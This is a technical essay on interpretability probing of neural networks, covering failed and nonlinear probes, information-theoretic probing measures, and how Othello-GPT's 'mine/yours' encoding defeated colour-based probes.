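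The decoders could identify which way a face was pointing from scans of every face patch, and the neurons there also carried this information. The decoders could not identify whose face it was from the scans, even though neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain carried that information very strongly. The contrast was sharpest in a patch called AL, whose neurons encode both viewpoint and identity.

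The researchers attribute this to how the neurons are arranged. Each point in a scan adds up the activity of many neurons. Suppose 100 of them share a point, and 50 respond to one man and 50 to another. The sum is the same for both men, but a decoder with access to each neuron could easily tell them apart. If neurons that respond to the same thing sit together, so that 80 of the 100 respond to a left profile, the sum changes with the viewpoint and a decoder can detect it from the scan. According to the study, the responses that encode identity are only weakly clustered.

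A probe normally receives every activation separately, so it doesn't have this exact problem. Researchers reintroduce it when they average activations over the squares of a board, or compress a large layer to a few dozen numbers to save computing time. A probe for "an enemy is to my left" could fail on the averages even if it would succeed on the full layer.

The study also shows a weakness of positive controls. Viewpoint would have made an excellent control for identity, since it involved the same animals, scans and brain regions. The decoders detected viewpoint but still missed identity, because the brain encodes it differently. Passing a control is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect concepts the network stores in another way, and researchers usually don't know how the network stores a concept.

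### A failed probe and the search for the fault

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports an unusually thorough investigation of a failed probe on Google's language model Gemma 4 31B. Although this model uses language, the steps of the investigation also apply to other agents. Each prompt described a small map in which two first moves, A and B, led along separate paths of named places to rewards, and the model had to answer A or B. The study tested whether the model's activations just before its answer encoded the second place on the path it was about to reject.

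Sion wrote down the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data only once. The maps came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and the probe had to pick the right place out of six on both maps of a pair. Guessing would succeed on about 2.8 percent of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's answer, reached 19.5 percent. The probe clearly failed, and there was enough data to rule out bad luck.

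On a much simpler task, the same kind of probe could not reliably pick out even names that the prompt explicitly linked to a move. Yet ordinary linear probes recovered the model's choice from the activations with 97 to 100 percent accuracy, so the activations were usable. The fault lay in the failed probe, which represented each name by a fixed vector that did not depend on the prompt, so its failure is not evidence about rejected paths.

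Using the model's activations at the point where it reads each name solved that problem but exposed another. Only two places on each map were two steps from the start, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the one on the chosen path could identify the other by elimination. A control that did this was right on 82 percent of pairs, compared with 69 percent for the probe, so a high score from the probe would have been as uninformative as its low one.

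Sion then redesigned the maps in pairs. The rejected path now forked, with a reward at the end of one branch and a dead end on the other, and the second map in each pair swapped the two. The model's choice and the activations for the two candidate names were identical on both maps, so a decoder that used only these had to give the same answer for both and could be right on only half of the maps. A similar test would work in the grid-world, using pairs of boards that differ only in which of two side corridors is blocked. The agent would have to make the same move on both boards.

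In this version's positive control, the probe had to pick the first place on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80 percent accuracy, a threshold set in advance. It reached 40 percent. The probe scored 48 percent for the rejected path, about what guessing would give, but Sion classed that result as inconclusive because the control had failed.

Part of the problem was that the procedure chose layer 56 by its score on the rejected path. Those scores were all close to chance, so the choice of layer was practically random. At layer 40, the control's score rose to 75 percent. It also rose steadily with more training data, from 39 percent with about 218 maps to 62 percent with 421 and 75 percent with 852. With more maps, the control passed at 89 percent on new data, and a second control, the continuation of the chosen path, reached 76 percent.

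The score for the rejected path was still only 52.1 percent, with an interval from 48.0 to 55.7 percent. This failure is much stronger evidence than the first, because the probe could now find comparable information about the chosen path, but it doesn't rule out a weak signal. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of related maps would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting a score two percentage points above guessing, and decided not to run it.

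The probe did not fail on every version of the task. When the rules that differed between the two maps came before the names in the prompt, it identified the open branch of the rejected path 70 percent of the time. In that order, the activations for the names could also differ between the maps, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the 70 percent result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model never represents anything about the path it rejects.

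## Can a concept be present in a form that a linear probe misses?

A linear probe can only multiply activations by weights and add up the results, and better labels, more data and the right layer can't remove this limit. If a concept depends on how two activations interact, the probe may do no better than guessing, even though both activations are easy to read.

### Armed and hostile

Suppose the grid-world also contains guards. Hostile guards attack the agent only when it is unarmed, and friendly guards attack it only when it is armed. The network holds two features, a for "the agent is armed" and b for "the guard is hostile", each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The agent is in danger exactly when a and b differ, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features.

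| Armed (a) | Hostile (b) | Danger | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |

A linear probe computes s = w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "danger" if s is positive. Getting both dangerous cases right requires w₁ − w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two safe cases require w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c < 0, which add up to c < 0. Since c can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe of a and b gets all four cases right.

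A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. With s = a − b − 1, it is wrong only about an unarmed agent facing a hostile guard, so it scores 75 percent if the four cases are equally common. Logistic regression doesn't find this probe, because it minimises a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. This probe has an average loss of 1.00, while one with all its weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69. Zero weights are optimal here because neither feature alone predicts danger, so the trained probe gives every board a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

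In a real sample, the four cases are never exactly equally common, and the probe tends to classify the slightly more common ones correctly. Its accuracy may therefore be 25, 50 or 75 percent even though all its probabilities are close to 0.5.

If the researcher adds the product ab as a third input, the probe scores 100 percent, because ab is −1 in both dangerous cases and +1 in both safe ones. A probe with a hidden layer can learn a similar combination without being given the product. A linear probe can detect many other combinations without the product or a hidden layer. For example, if the agent were in danger only when it was armed and facing a hostile guard, s = a + b − 1 would be right in all four cases.

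It is less clear whether the network represents danger. Linear probes for "armed" and "hostile" would both succeed, so the information is there, but the network may never have combined the two. A later layer could combine them with two neurons, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), whose outputs sum to 2 in the safe cases and 0 in the dangerous ones. A linear probe on that layer would detect danger easily. If no layer combines them, the network represents only the two features separately, and a nonlinear probe that detects danger is computing the combination itself.

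### Why a stronger probe is no simple remedy

A network computes its activations h(X) from its input X, and computation can't add information about a concept C that the input lacked. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(C; h(X)) ≤ I(C; X)

As before, I is mutual information in bits. If different inputs always produce different activations, the two sides are equal. A large enough probe could then work out the board from the activations and apply the researcher's labelling rule to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, with enough data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input.

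Such a probe could learn Stockfish's "threats" score from AlphaZero's input alone, so its success on the activations would reveal little about the network. A probe can therefore miss a concept the network has if it is too weak, or find one the network never computed if it is too strong. Several researchers have tried to avoid both problems by measuring how easily a probe can extract the concept, rather than whether it can.

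### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same probes on these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

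| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its score on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's nearly identical score.

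In the grid-world, the researcher could assign a random label to each of the 64 squares where the agent can stand. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies that take written instructions. It progressively widens the probe's hidden layer and compares the gains on real and shuffled labels. If the score rises only on real labels, the wider probe is probably using information in the activations.

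Selectivity results can conflict with those of other tests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74 percent accuracy on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that also counts the effort of learning the concept. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is zero bits when p is 1, and one bit when p is 1/2, as in an even guess between two labels.

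The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the cost of learning it has to count too. In the simpler of the two versions, the sender transmits a first batch of labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, probe trained on earlier batches)

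where the sum runs over all later labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 boards with yes-or-no labels. A probe trained on one network's activations gives each answer a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 boards, so encoding each of those labels takes 1 bit. It then learns the concept and gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, which takes 0.029 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.029, or about 126 bits. A probe trained on another network's activations stays at 0.5 for 800 boards before reaching 0.98, so its total is about 806 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the concept is much easier to learn from the first network's activations.

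Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), which would suggest that the activations contain no special information about parts of speech. But the description length was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits). One layer up, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

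### Usable information

The third proposal makes the limits of the probe part of the definition. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, although nobody without the key can use it. They therefore choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

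H_V(C | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(C | X) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X)

H_V(C) is the lowest average loss that a predictor from the family V can achieve when predicting C without any input. The V-information I_V is the number of bits by which access to X lowers that loss.

In the example with the guards, danger is present half the time, so H_V(C) is 1 bit. Linear probes on a and b still have a loss of 1 bit, so the V-information is 0. If V also includes probes that can multiply a and b, the loss falls to 0 and the V-information rises to 1 bit. It also rises to 1 bit for linear probes if they read the later layer with the two extra neurons. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase between layers, because the network has already done some of the computation that the probe would otherwise have to do. If V contains every possible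 function, V-information equals mutual information. For ordinary linear regression, it is r² multiplied by the variance of the labels.

The result depends on the choice of V. For an agent, the natural choice is the set of functions that its remaining layers can compute, but that set is hard to specify. A linear V is too strict for an early layer, which may have ten nonlinear layers after it, while an unlimited V would include computations that the agent never performs.

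All three measures make it harder to mistake a powerful probe's computation for the network's, but they don't settle the example with the guards. A small nonlinear probe can learn XOR from a few dozen boards and does badly on random labels, so it would get high selectivity, a short description and 1 bit of V-information even from a network that never combined the two features. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes as a sign of nonlinear representation. Here the gap could just as well mean that the probe combined the features itself.

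Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input, the usual baseline, helps a little. If the nonlinear probe does much better on the activations than on the raw board, the network has at least extracted "armed" and "hostile". To find out whether it has combined them into "dangerous", the researcher can train a linear probe for danger on later layers, or change one of the two features and see how the agent reacts.

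### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the preference for simple probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a concept and the activations:

I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept, and H(C | h) is the uncertainty that remains when the activations are known. Nobody can measure H(C | h) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data is never lower than H(C | h), so subtracting that loss from H(C) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the concept. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. In the example with the guards, the linear probe shows that the activations contain at least 0 bits about danger, which is true but uninformative. The probe with the product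 shows that they contain at least 1 bit, which is the actual amount.

On this view, reading a concept from the activations is the same as learning to compute it from them. Pimentel and colleagues also object that choosing probes for their selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" acknowledges that BERT, the language model it studied, almost certainly gives every sentence different activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. The paper grants that many researchers really want to know how easy a property is to extract, and recommends defining ease of extraction more rigorously.

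Their results also show how much information even a strong probe can miss. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while one on simple word vectors left 0.23. BERT's activations also identify the word, so a perfect probe on them would have left no more uncertainty than a probe on the word vectors.

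The two sides are largely answering different questions. A strong probe better tests whether the information has disappeared, while a limited one better tests whether the agent could use it easily. So it makes sense to try a stronger probe after a linear one fails. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) does this with the image model DINOv3, whose linear probes were less accurate for intense cases than for moderate ones. Two nonlinear probes had the same weakness, so the paper concludes that the representation itself resolves intense cases poorly. That inference is reasonable, but another kind of probe might still succeed.

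### What equal outputs prove

Mahran (2026) states this limitation exactly in the preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Let φ(s) be the network's representation of a situation s, and p the probe. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, then φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) must differ too, because a function can't give two outputs for the same input. The network therefore separates the two situations. If the outputs are equal, the network may still separate them, because the probe may give two different representations the same output. Equal outputs prove that the network merges the situations only if the probe always gives different representations different outputs.

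A linear probe combines all the activations of a layer into one number, which loses nearly all the information in them. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the activations (1, 1) and (2, 3) both give a weighted sum of 1. In the example with the guards, logistic regression gives all four cases the same probability, although the network represents them differently.

The positive half of the result is also limited. It shows that the activations for two boards differ, but the difference could come from a coin in the corner rather than from danger.

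The simplest test that misses no difference in a layer's activations is to compare them directly. The researcher could build two boards that differ only in whether the agent is in danger and compare all the layer's activations. If they are identical, later layers cannot distinguish the boards unless the information reaches them by another route. This would prove that the distinction is missing, but only for that pair of boards and that layer. In practice, activations are rarely identical, and a tiny difference doesn't show whether the agent can use it.

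### Encodings that defeat a linear probe

The clearest documented case of a concept that a linear probe misses is in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry their activations forward, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Even the smallest network, with 48 activations, repeated 95 percent of the sequences perfectly.

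In the larger networks, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the activations, and a linear method could find them. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of the signal. This is like storing the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the number 0.352. To read the second digit, one has to subtract 0.3 and enlarge what is left. The amount to subtract depends on the first digit, so no single linear function can recover the second digit from every such number. The researchers call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

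They tested this with interventions that tried to replace one symbol in the network's memory with another. The table gives the percentage of attempts after which the network produced the intended sequence:

| Assumed encoding | 64 activations | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol per position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of neighbouring symbols | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
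| By size of signal | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Csordás and colleagues also trained probes on the networks with 64 activations. Neither the linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear probe could recover the sequence. The only probes that succeeded decoded one symbol at a time and used each result to find the next. A researcher who had tried only the first two kinds might well have concluded that the network does not retain its input, although it repeats 97 percent of the sequences without a mistake.

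The network probably uses this encoding because it has only 64 activations. Giving every symbol in every position its own direction would require about 300 directions, while the onion needs only 30. The task is artificial, and the researchers point out that an onion suits memories that a network reads out in order. They don't know whether such encodings occur in networks trained on realistic tasks.

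Circles are a milder case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. They also showed with interventions that two models use the circles to calculate with dates. Engels and colleagues clarify that such features are still linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, but they need more than one dimension.

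If the days of the week are represented as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, whether a linear probe succeeds depends on the label. A probe can pick out Monday, because a straight line can separate one point from the rest, but no straight line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If the label is the number of the day from 1 to 7, the best weighted sum of the two coordinates reaches an r² of only 0.66, because days 1 and 7 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. The same could happen with a robot's heading, where 359 degrees is almost the same as 0. Probing for the sine and cosine of the angle instead solves this problem.

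Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the circle in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states with little in between, which suggests that it is less continuous than it looked. Mentioning a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees towards the next or previous day, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. A probe for "time since Monday" that assumed a smooth circle would therefore look for the time of day in the wrong place.

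*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026), an example without language, trains networks to summarise how a physical system moves. For a pendulum, the summary had very few dimensions, and the pendulum's state was a nonlinear function of it, so the study passed the summary through 512 random nonlinear units and trained a linear probe on those. For a moving dot, whose summary already had 512 dimensions, a plain linear probe was enough. The two systems differ in more than the size of the summary, but the pattern matches that in the recurrent networks, where the nonlinear encodings appeared when space was limited.

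### How common are they?

There are good reasons to expect linear encodings in most large networks. Each neuron typically starts by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can extract a linearly encoded concept in a single step. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe a related argument about the last layer of a classifier. That layer has to make the classes linearly separable because only a weighted sum follows it, but earlier layers don't have to.

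For an agent, this argument applies to its moves but not necessarily to the concepts behind them. Danger may require a step left on one board and a step up on another. The last layer then has to separate "left" from "up", but it doesn't need a single direction in activation space for danger.

Linear probes have also often succeeded. They recovered the plans of the Sokoban agent, itself a recurrent network, and many concepts in AlphaZero. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, the encoding of the board appeared nonlinear but turned out to be linear once researchers changed the labels. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) studies a network that learns to predict a simulated world with two rooms. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an r² of 0.998, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.999.

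This record probably overstates how common linear encodings are. Researchers usually start with linear probes, and finding a concept makes a better paper than missing one. Positions and next moves are also among the easiest things to look for. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports considerable evidence that many representations contain more than linear structure. Its main example is grammar, where the standard probe for sentence structure is quadratic.

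Nobody seems to have measured how often agents trained by reinforcement learning encode concepts nonlinearly. When a probe fails on a wide layer, the evidence so far suggests that a bad label or too little data is a more likely cause than nonlinear encoding. Nonlinear encoding becomes more plausible if the layer is narrow, the agent has to remember a sequence, or the concept is an angle or an exclusive combination of simpler features.

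## Can the agent divide situations differently from the people who label them?

A probe that fails with one set of labels may succeed with another, even if the network, the layer and the kind of probe stay the same. The best-documented case comes from the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in a game.

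### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a legal next move in Othello, using 20 million lists of randomly chosen legal moves, such as "D3, C5, …". The network never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorisation can't explain this, because the network did almost as well when the researchers removed every game with one of the four opening moves from the training data. Its error rate on games with all four openings was still only 0.02 percent.

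Othello-GPT is a sequence model, not an agent trained by reward. It wasn't trained to win, and the games it learned from weren't played to win either. But it uses no natural language, and a short program can compute the correct label for every square, so it has been a convenient test case for probing.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1 percent of squares, depending on the layer. On an untrained network they were wrong on 27 to 29 percent, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 percent of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

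The linear result is even weaker than it looks. About 46 percent of squares are empty in a typical sample of positions, and these are easy to identify from the move list. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 46 + 54/2 = 73 percent of squares, which is not much worse than the linear probes.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network and changed only the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. A linear probe was now right on up to 99.6 percent of squares. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version of the network and found nearly the same thing. The table gives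 the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly in its best layer, together with the results of a re-analysis by Garg from 2026:

| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, linear | 79.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 74 |
| Black or white, nonlinear | 98.3 | 98.7 | – | 89 |
| Mine or yours, linear | – | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99 |

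Garg also computed a floor for these probes, using simple features that recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored later changes of colour. These features predicted black, white or empty with 80 percent accuracy. The linear probe reached only 74 percent, so it had failed in the strict sense. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81 percent, and the linear probe closed 92 percent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

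Garg's floor is demanding. The black-and-white probe would have counted as a modest success against features that recorded only the square and the move number, which predicted 62 percent. But the richer floor is more sensible, because working out the colour changes is the difficult part of tracking an Othello board. Garg trained his probes on less data than the earlier researchers did, which probably explains why his nonlinear probe reached only 89 percent. It can't explain why the linear probe failed, since the studies with more data got similar results from linear probes.

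Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They edited the activations so that one disc appeared to belong to the other player, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors. Adding a single vector from the linear probe in each layer reduced the average to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used the nonlinear probe, reduced it to 0.12.

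### Whose disc and whose turn

Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

colour = o × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. This is the same exclusive-or as in the example with the armed agent and the hostile guard. A black disc on D3 may stay black for ten moves, but it alternates between "mine" and "yours" with every turn. If the network has one direction for "mine" on D3, the activation along it is positive for black discs on half of the turns and for white discs on the other half. A linear probe for colour therefore finds nothing in it to use, even if a second direction encodes whose turn it is.

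Dividing the discs into "mine" and "yours" is useful to a network because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on which discs belong to the current player, and that Othello-GPT has to predict moves for Black and White in turn. With "mine" and "yours", it can apply one rule at every step, while "black" and "white" would require two. They also examined the network's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier moves in the list. In the fourth layer, they classed about 87 percent of the heads as tracking the current player's moves and nearly all the others as tracking the opponent's. AlphaZero's designers built a similar division into its input, which lists the current player's pieces separately from the opponent's.

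The failure of the first linear probes therefore has two correct descriptions. One is nonlinear encoding, because the activations hold the colour of every disc but no weighted sum of them recovers it. The other is ontology mismatch, because the network divides discs by owner and the researchers divided them by colour. We can't use the activations to choose between these descriptions, because both fit all the activations.

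Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that computes the force of gravity between two objects. Suppose one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. Someone who thinks in distances would call that a nonlinear encoding of distance. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so one could just as well call it a linear encoding of the natural quantity.

### When the description matters

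The choice of description doesn't matter if the only question is whether the network has kept track of the board. The nonlinear probe was enough to answer that question with the original labels.

After a probe fails, a researcher who suspects a nonlinear encoding trains a stronger probe, while one who suspects an ontology mismatch looks for new labels. Both approaches worked in Othello, but the new labels gave a slightly higher score with a much simpler probe and let researchers edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector. New labels also avoid the need for a strong probe, which might compute the concept itself.

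The choice also matters when a probe is used on situations unlike its training data. Suppose someone trains a linear probe for black and white only on positions where it is Black's turn. All of Black's discs are then "mine", so the probe learns to detect which discs are "mine" and scores nearly 100 percent. On White's turns, it will label nearly every disc with the wrong colour. Someone who believed the probe had found the discs' colour would not expect this. The same could happen in the grid-world if a researcher trained a probe for "this guard is hostile" only on levels where the agent is unarmed.

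"Mine" and "yours" are human labels too, and the network may divide the discs differently. Black and White normally alternate, so the network could treat every disc as "mine" or "yours" by counting whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. That shortcut fails when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the move list doesn't mark passes. Garg reports that Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94 percent of all positions and in 98.67 percent of those after a pass. It evidently does more than count, although it makes more mistakes after a pass. Probing for the owner of each disc just after a pass would be a good way to find out what it does instead.

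Relabelling can also mislead, because a researcher who is free to choose any labels can make any probe succeed. For example, she could label each situation by whether the first activation exceeds 0.5, and a linear probe would predict that label perfectly. The new labels should therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on the activations, and the researcher should test them on games she didn't use to choose them, as she should with any choice of layer.

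A good fit is not enough to show that the network relies on the distinction. Hazineh and colleagues also trained single-layer versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked about as well on these as on the first layer of the large network, but editing the activations did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. The evidence from the large network is strong because the probes, the edits and the attention heads all support the same division.

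### Chess, and a search for a second copy

Chess provides weaker evidence of the same effect, though researchers often cite it as a second example. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to continue the move lists of 16 million human chess games. Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with up to 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for an untrained network. Editing the activations to remove a piece raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41 to 92 percent.

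Karvonen adopted the labels "mine" and "yours" from Othello and trained one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. But when it is always White's turn, "mine" and "white" are the same label, so the probes would have succeeded whichever one the network uses. Karvonen reports no comparison between the two. A simple test would be to train a probe on White's moves and try it on Black's. The probe should label white pieces as black if the network encodes the owner, and work as before if it encodes the colour.

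One piece of evidence from chess does support the idea that the network represents pieces by owner. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many candidate features without any labels. One feature in the chess network was active when a knight belonging to the player to move stood on f3. This is a single example, and people still had to interpret it, but the method was not designed to look for ownership. The researchers judged their autoencoders by how well the features matched a list of board properties, and they acknowledge that this measure depends on their own preconceptions about what the network should represent.

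A network may also hold the same information twice, in two forms. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy of the board in Othello-GPT. They trained a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on the fifth layer, and it reached 99.4 percent accuracy. Then they removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, which scored 33 percent, a result they describe as no better than random. They take this to confirm that the representation is unique.

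That conclusion goes somewhat too far. A linear probe can only find another linear copy, so a nonlinear one could have survived. The probe would have missed a copy that encoded black and white, because converting colour to "mine" requires multiplying by t, just as converting "mine" to colour does. The earlier failure of the linear black-and-white probes makes a linear copy of that kind unlikely. The figure of 33 percent is also odd, because a probe that always answers "empty" would be right on about 46 percent of squares. Singh and colleagues don't explain why theirs did worse. The score would make sense if it gave the three labels equal weight, but that is a guess.

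Other networks seem to learn similar representations of the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They chose this method partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. After the mapping, the activations of different models were highly similar, which suggests that the task shapes the learned distinctions more than the network's design does. But Yuan and Søgaard compared the last hidden layer, where every model has to represent the same legal moves, and this may explain some of the similarity.

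### Finer, coarser and cross-cutting distinctions

The relation between an agent's distinctions and a human concept determines how well any probe can do. Suppose the agent sorts all situations into categories, and its activations are identical for any two situations in the same category. People sort the same situations by a concept label. There are three ways in which the two can differ:

- The agent's distinctions are **finer** if every one of its categories contains situations with only one label. It might distinguish threats from the left from threats from the right, where people speak only of threats.
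- They are **coarser** if it never separates two situations that have the same label, but puts some with different labels together.
- They are **cross-cutting** if at least one of its categories mixes labels and at least one label is spread over several categories.

A probe receives only the activations, so it has to give the same answer for every situation in a category. The best it can do is to give the most common label in each. If n(k, c) is the number of situations in category k with label c, and N is the total number, no probe can exceed an accuracy of

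best accuracy = (1/N) × Σₖ max over c of n(k, c)

This limit applies to probes of any size, trained on any amount of data. It assumes the probe can be as complicated as necessary, so a linear probe may do much worse.

If the agent's distinctions are finer than the labelers', each of its categories has only one label, so a sufficiently strong probe can reach 100 percent accuracy. A linear probe may not, because the categories that share a label could lie anywhere in the space of activations.

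An agent may make coarser distinctions than the people who label the situations. Suppose the labels give the distance to the nearest enemy, with 25 boards each for distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the agent only separates "near" (1 or 2) from "far" (3 or 4). A probe can then get at most 50 percent of the distances right. The result looks much better when measured by r², because a probe that answers 1.5 for "near" and 3.5 for "far" reaches 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. If the concept is yes-or-no, a coarser agent puts all situations in the same category, and no probe can beat guessing.

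Cross-cutting distinctions are probably the most common case in practice, and they produce scores that are easy to misread. Suppose that in the grid-world the game ends as soon as the agent collects the last coin. The researcher labels 100 boards by whether an enemy can reach the agent on its next move. The agent divides the same boards by whether it should leave its square to escape:

| Agent's category | Threat | No threat |
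|---|---|---|
| Must escape | 40 | 10 |
| Needn't escape | 10 | 40 |

The ten boards in the upper right show an enemy that is two squares away but about to block the only exit. The ten in the lower left show an enemy next to the agent, but the last coin is also within reach, so the game will end before the enemy can move. The best probe answers "threat" for the first category and "no threat" for the second, which is right on 40 + 40 = 80 boards. Switching its answer for either category would make it right on only 10 of that category's 50 boards instead of 40. So no probe, however large, can be right on more than 80 percent of the boards. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the agent's category removes only 0.28 bits.

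The agent in this example has made no mistakes, although a probe score of 80 percent makes it look as if the agent learned the concept imperfectly. Its own distinction is arguably more useful for playing the game, and a probe for "must escape" would score 100 percent.

A perfect probe would also score 80 percent if 20 percent of the labels were wrong at random. But random errors affect all kinds of boards, while the errors in this example fall into two groups that are easy to describe. Sorting the mistakes, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, can therefore distinguish random labeling errors from a difference in how the agent divides boards. Training a second agent would also help, because if it learns the same distinctions, probes on both agents should fail on the same boards.

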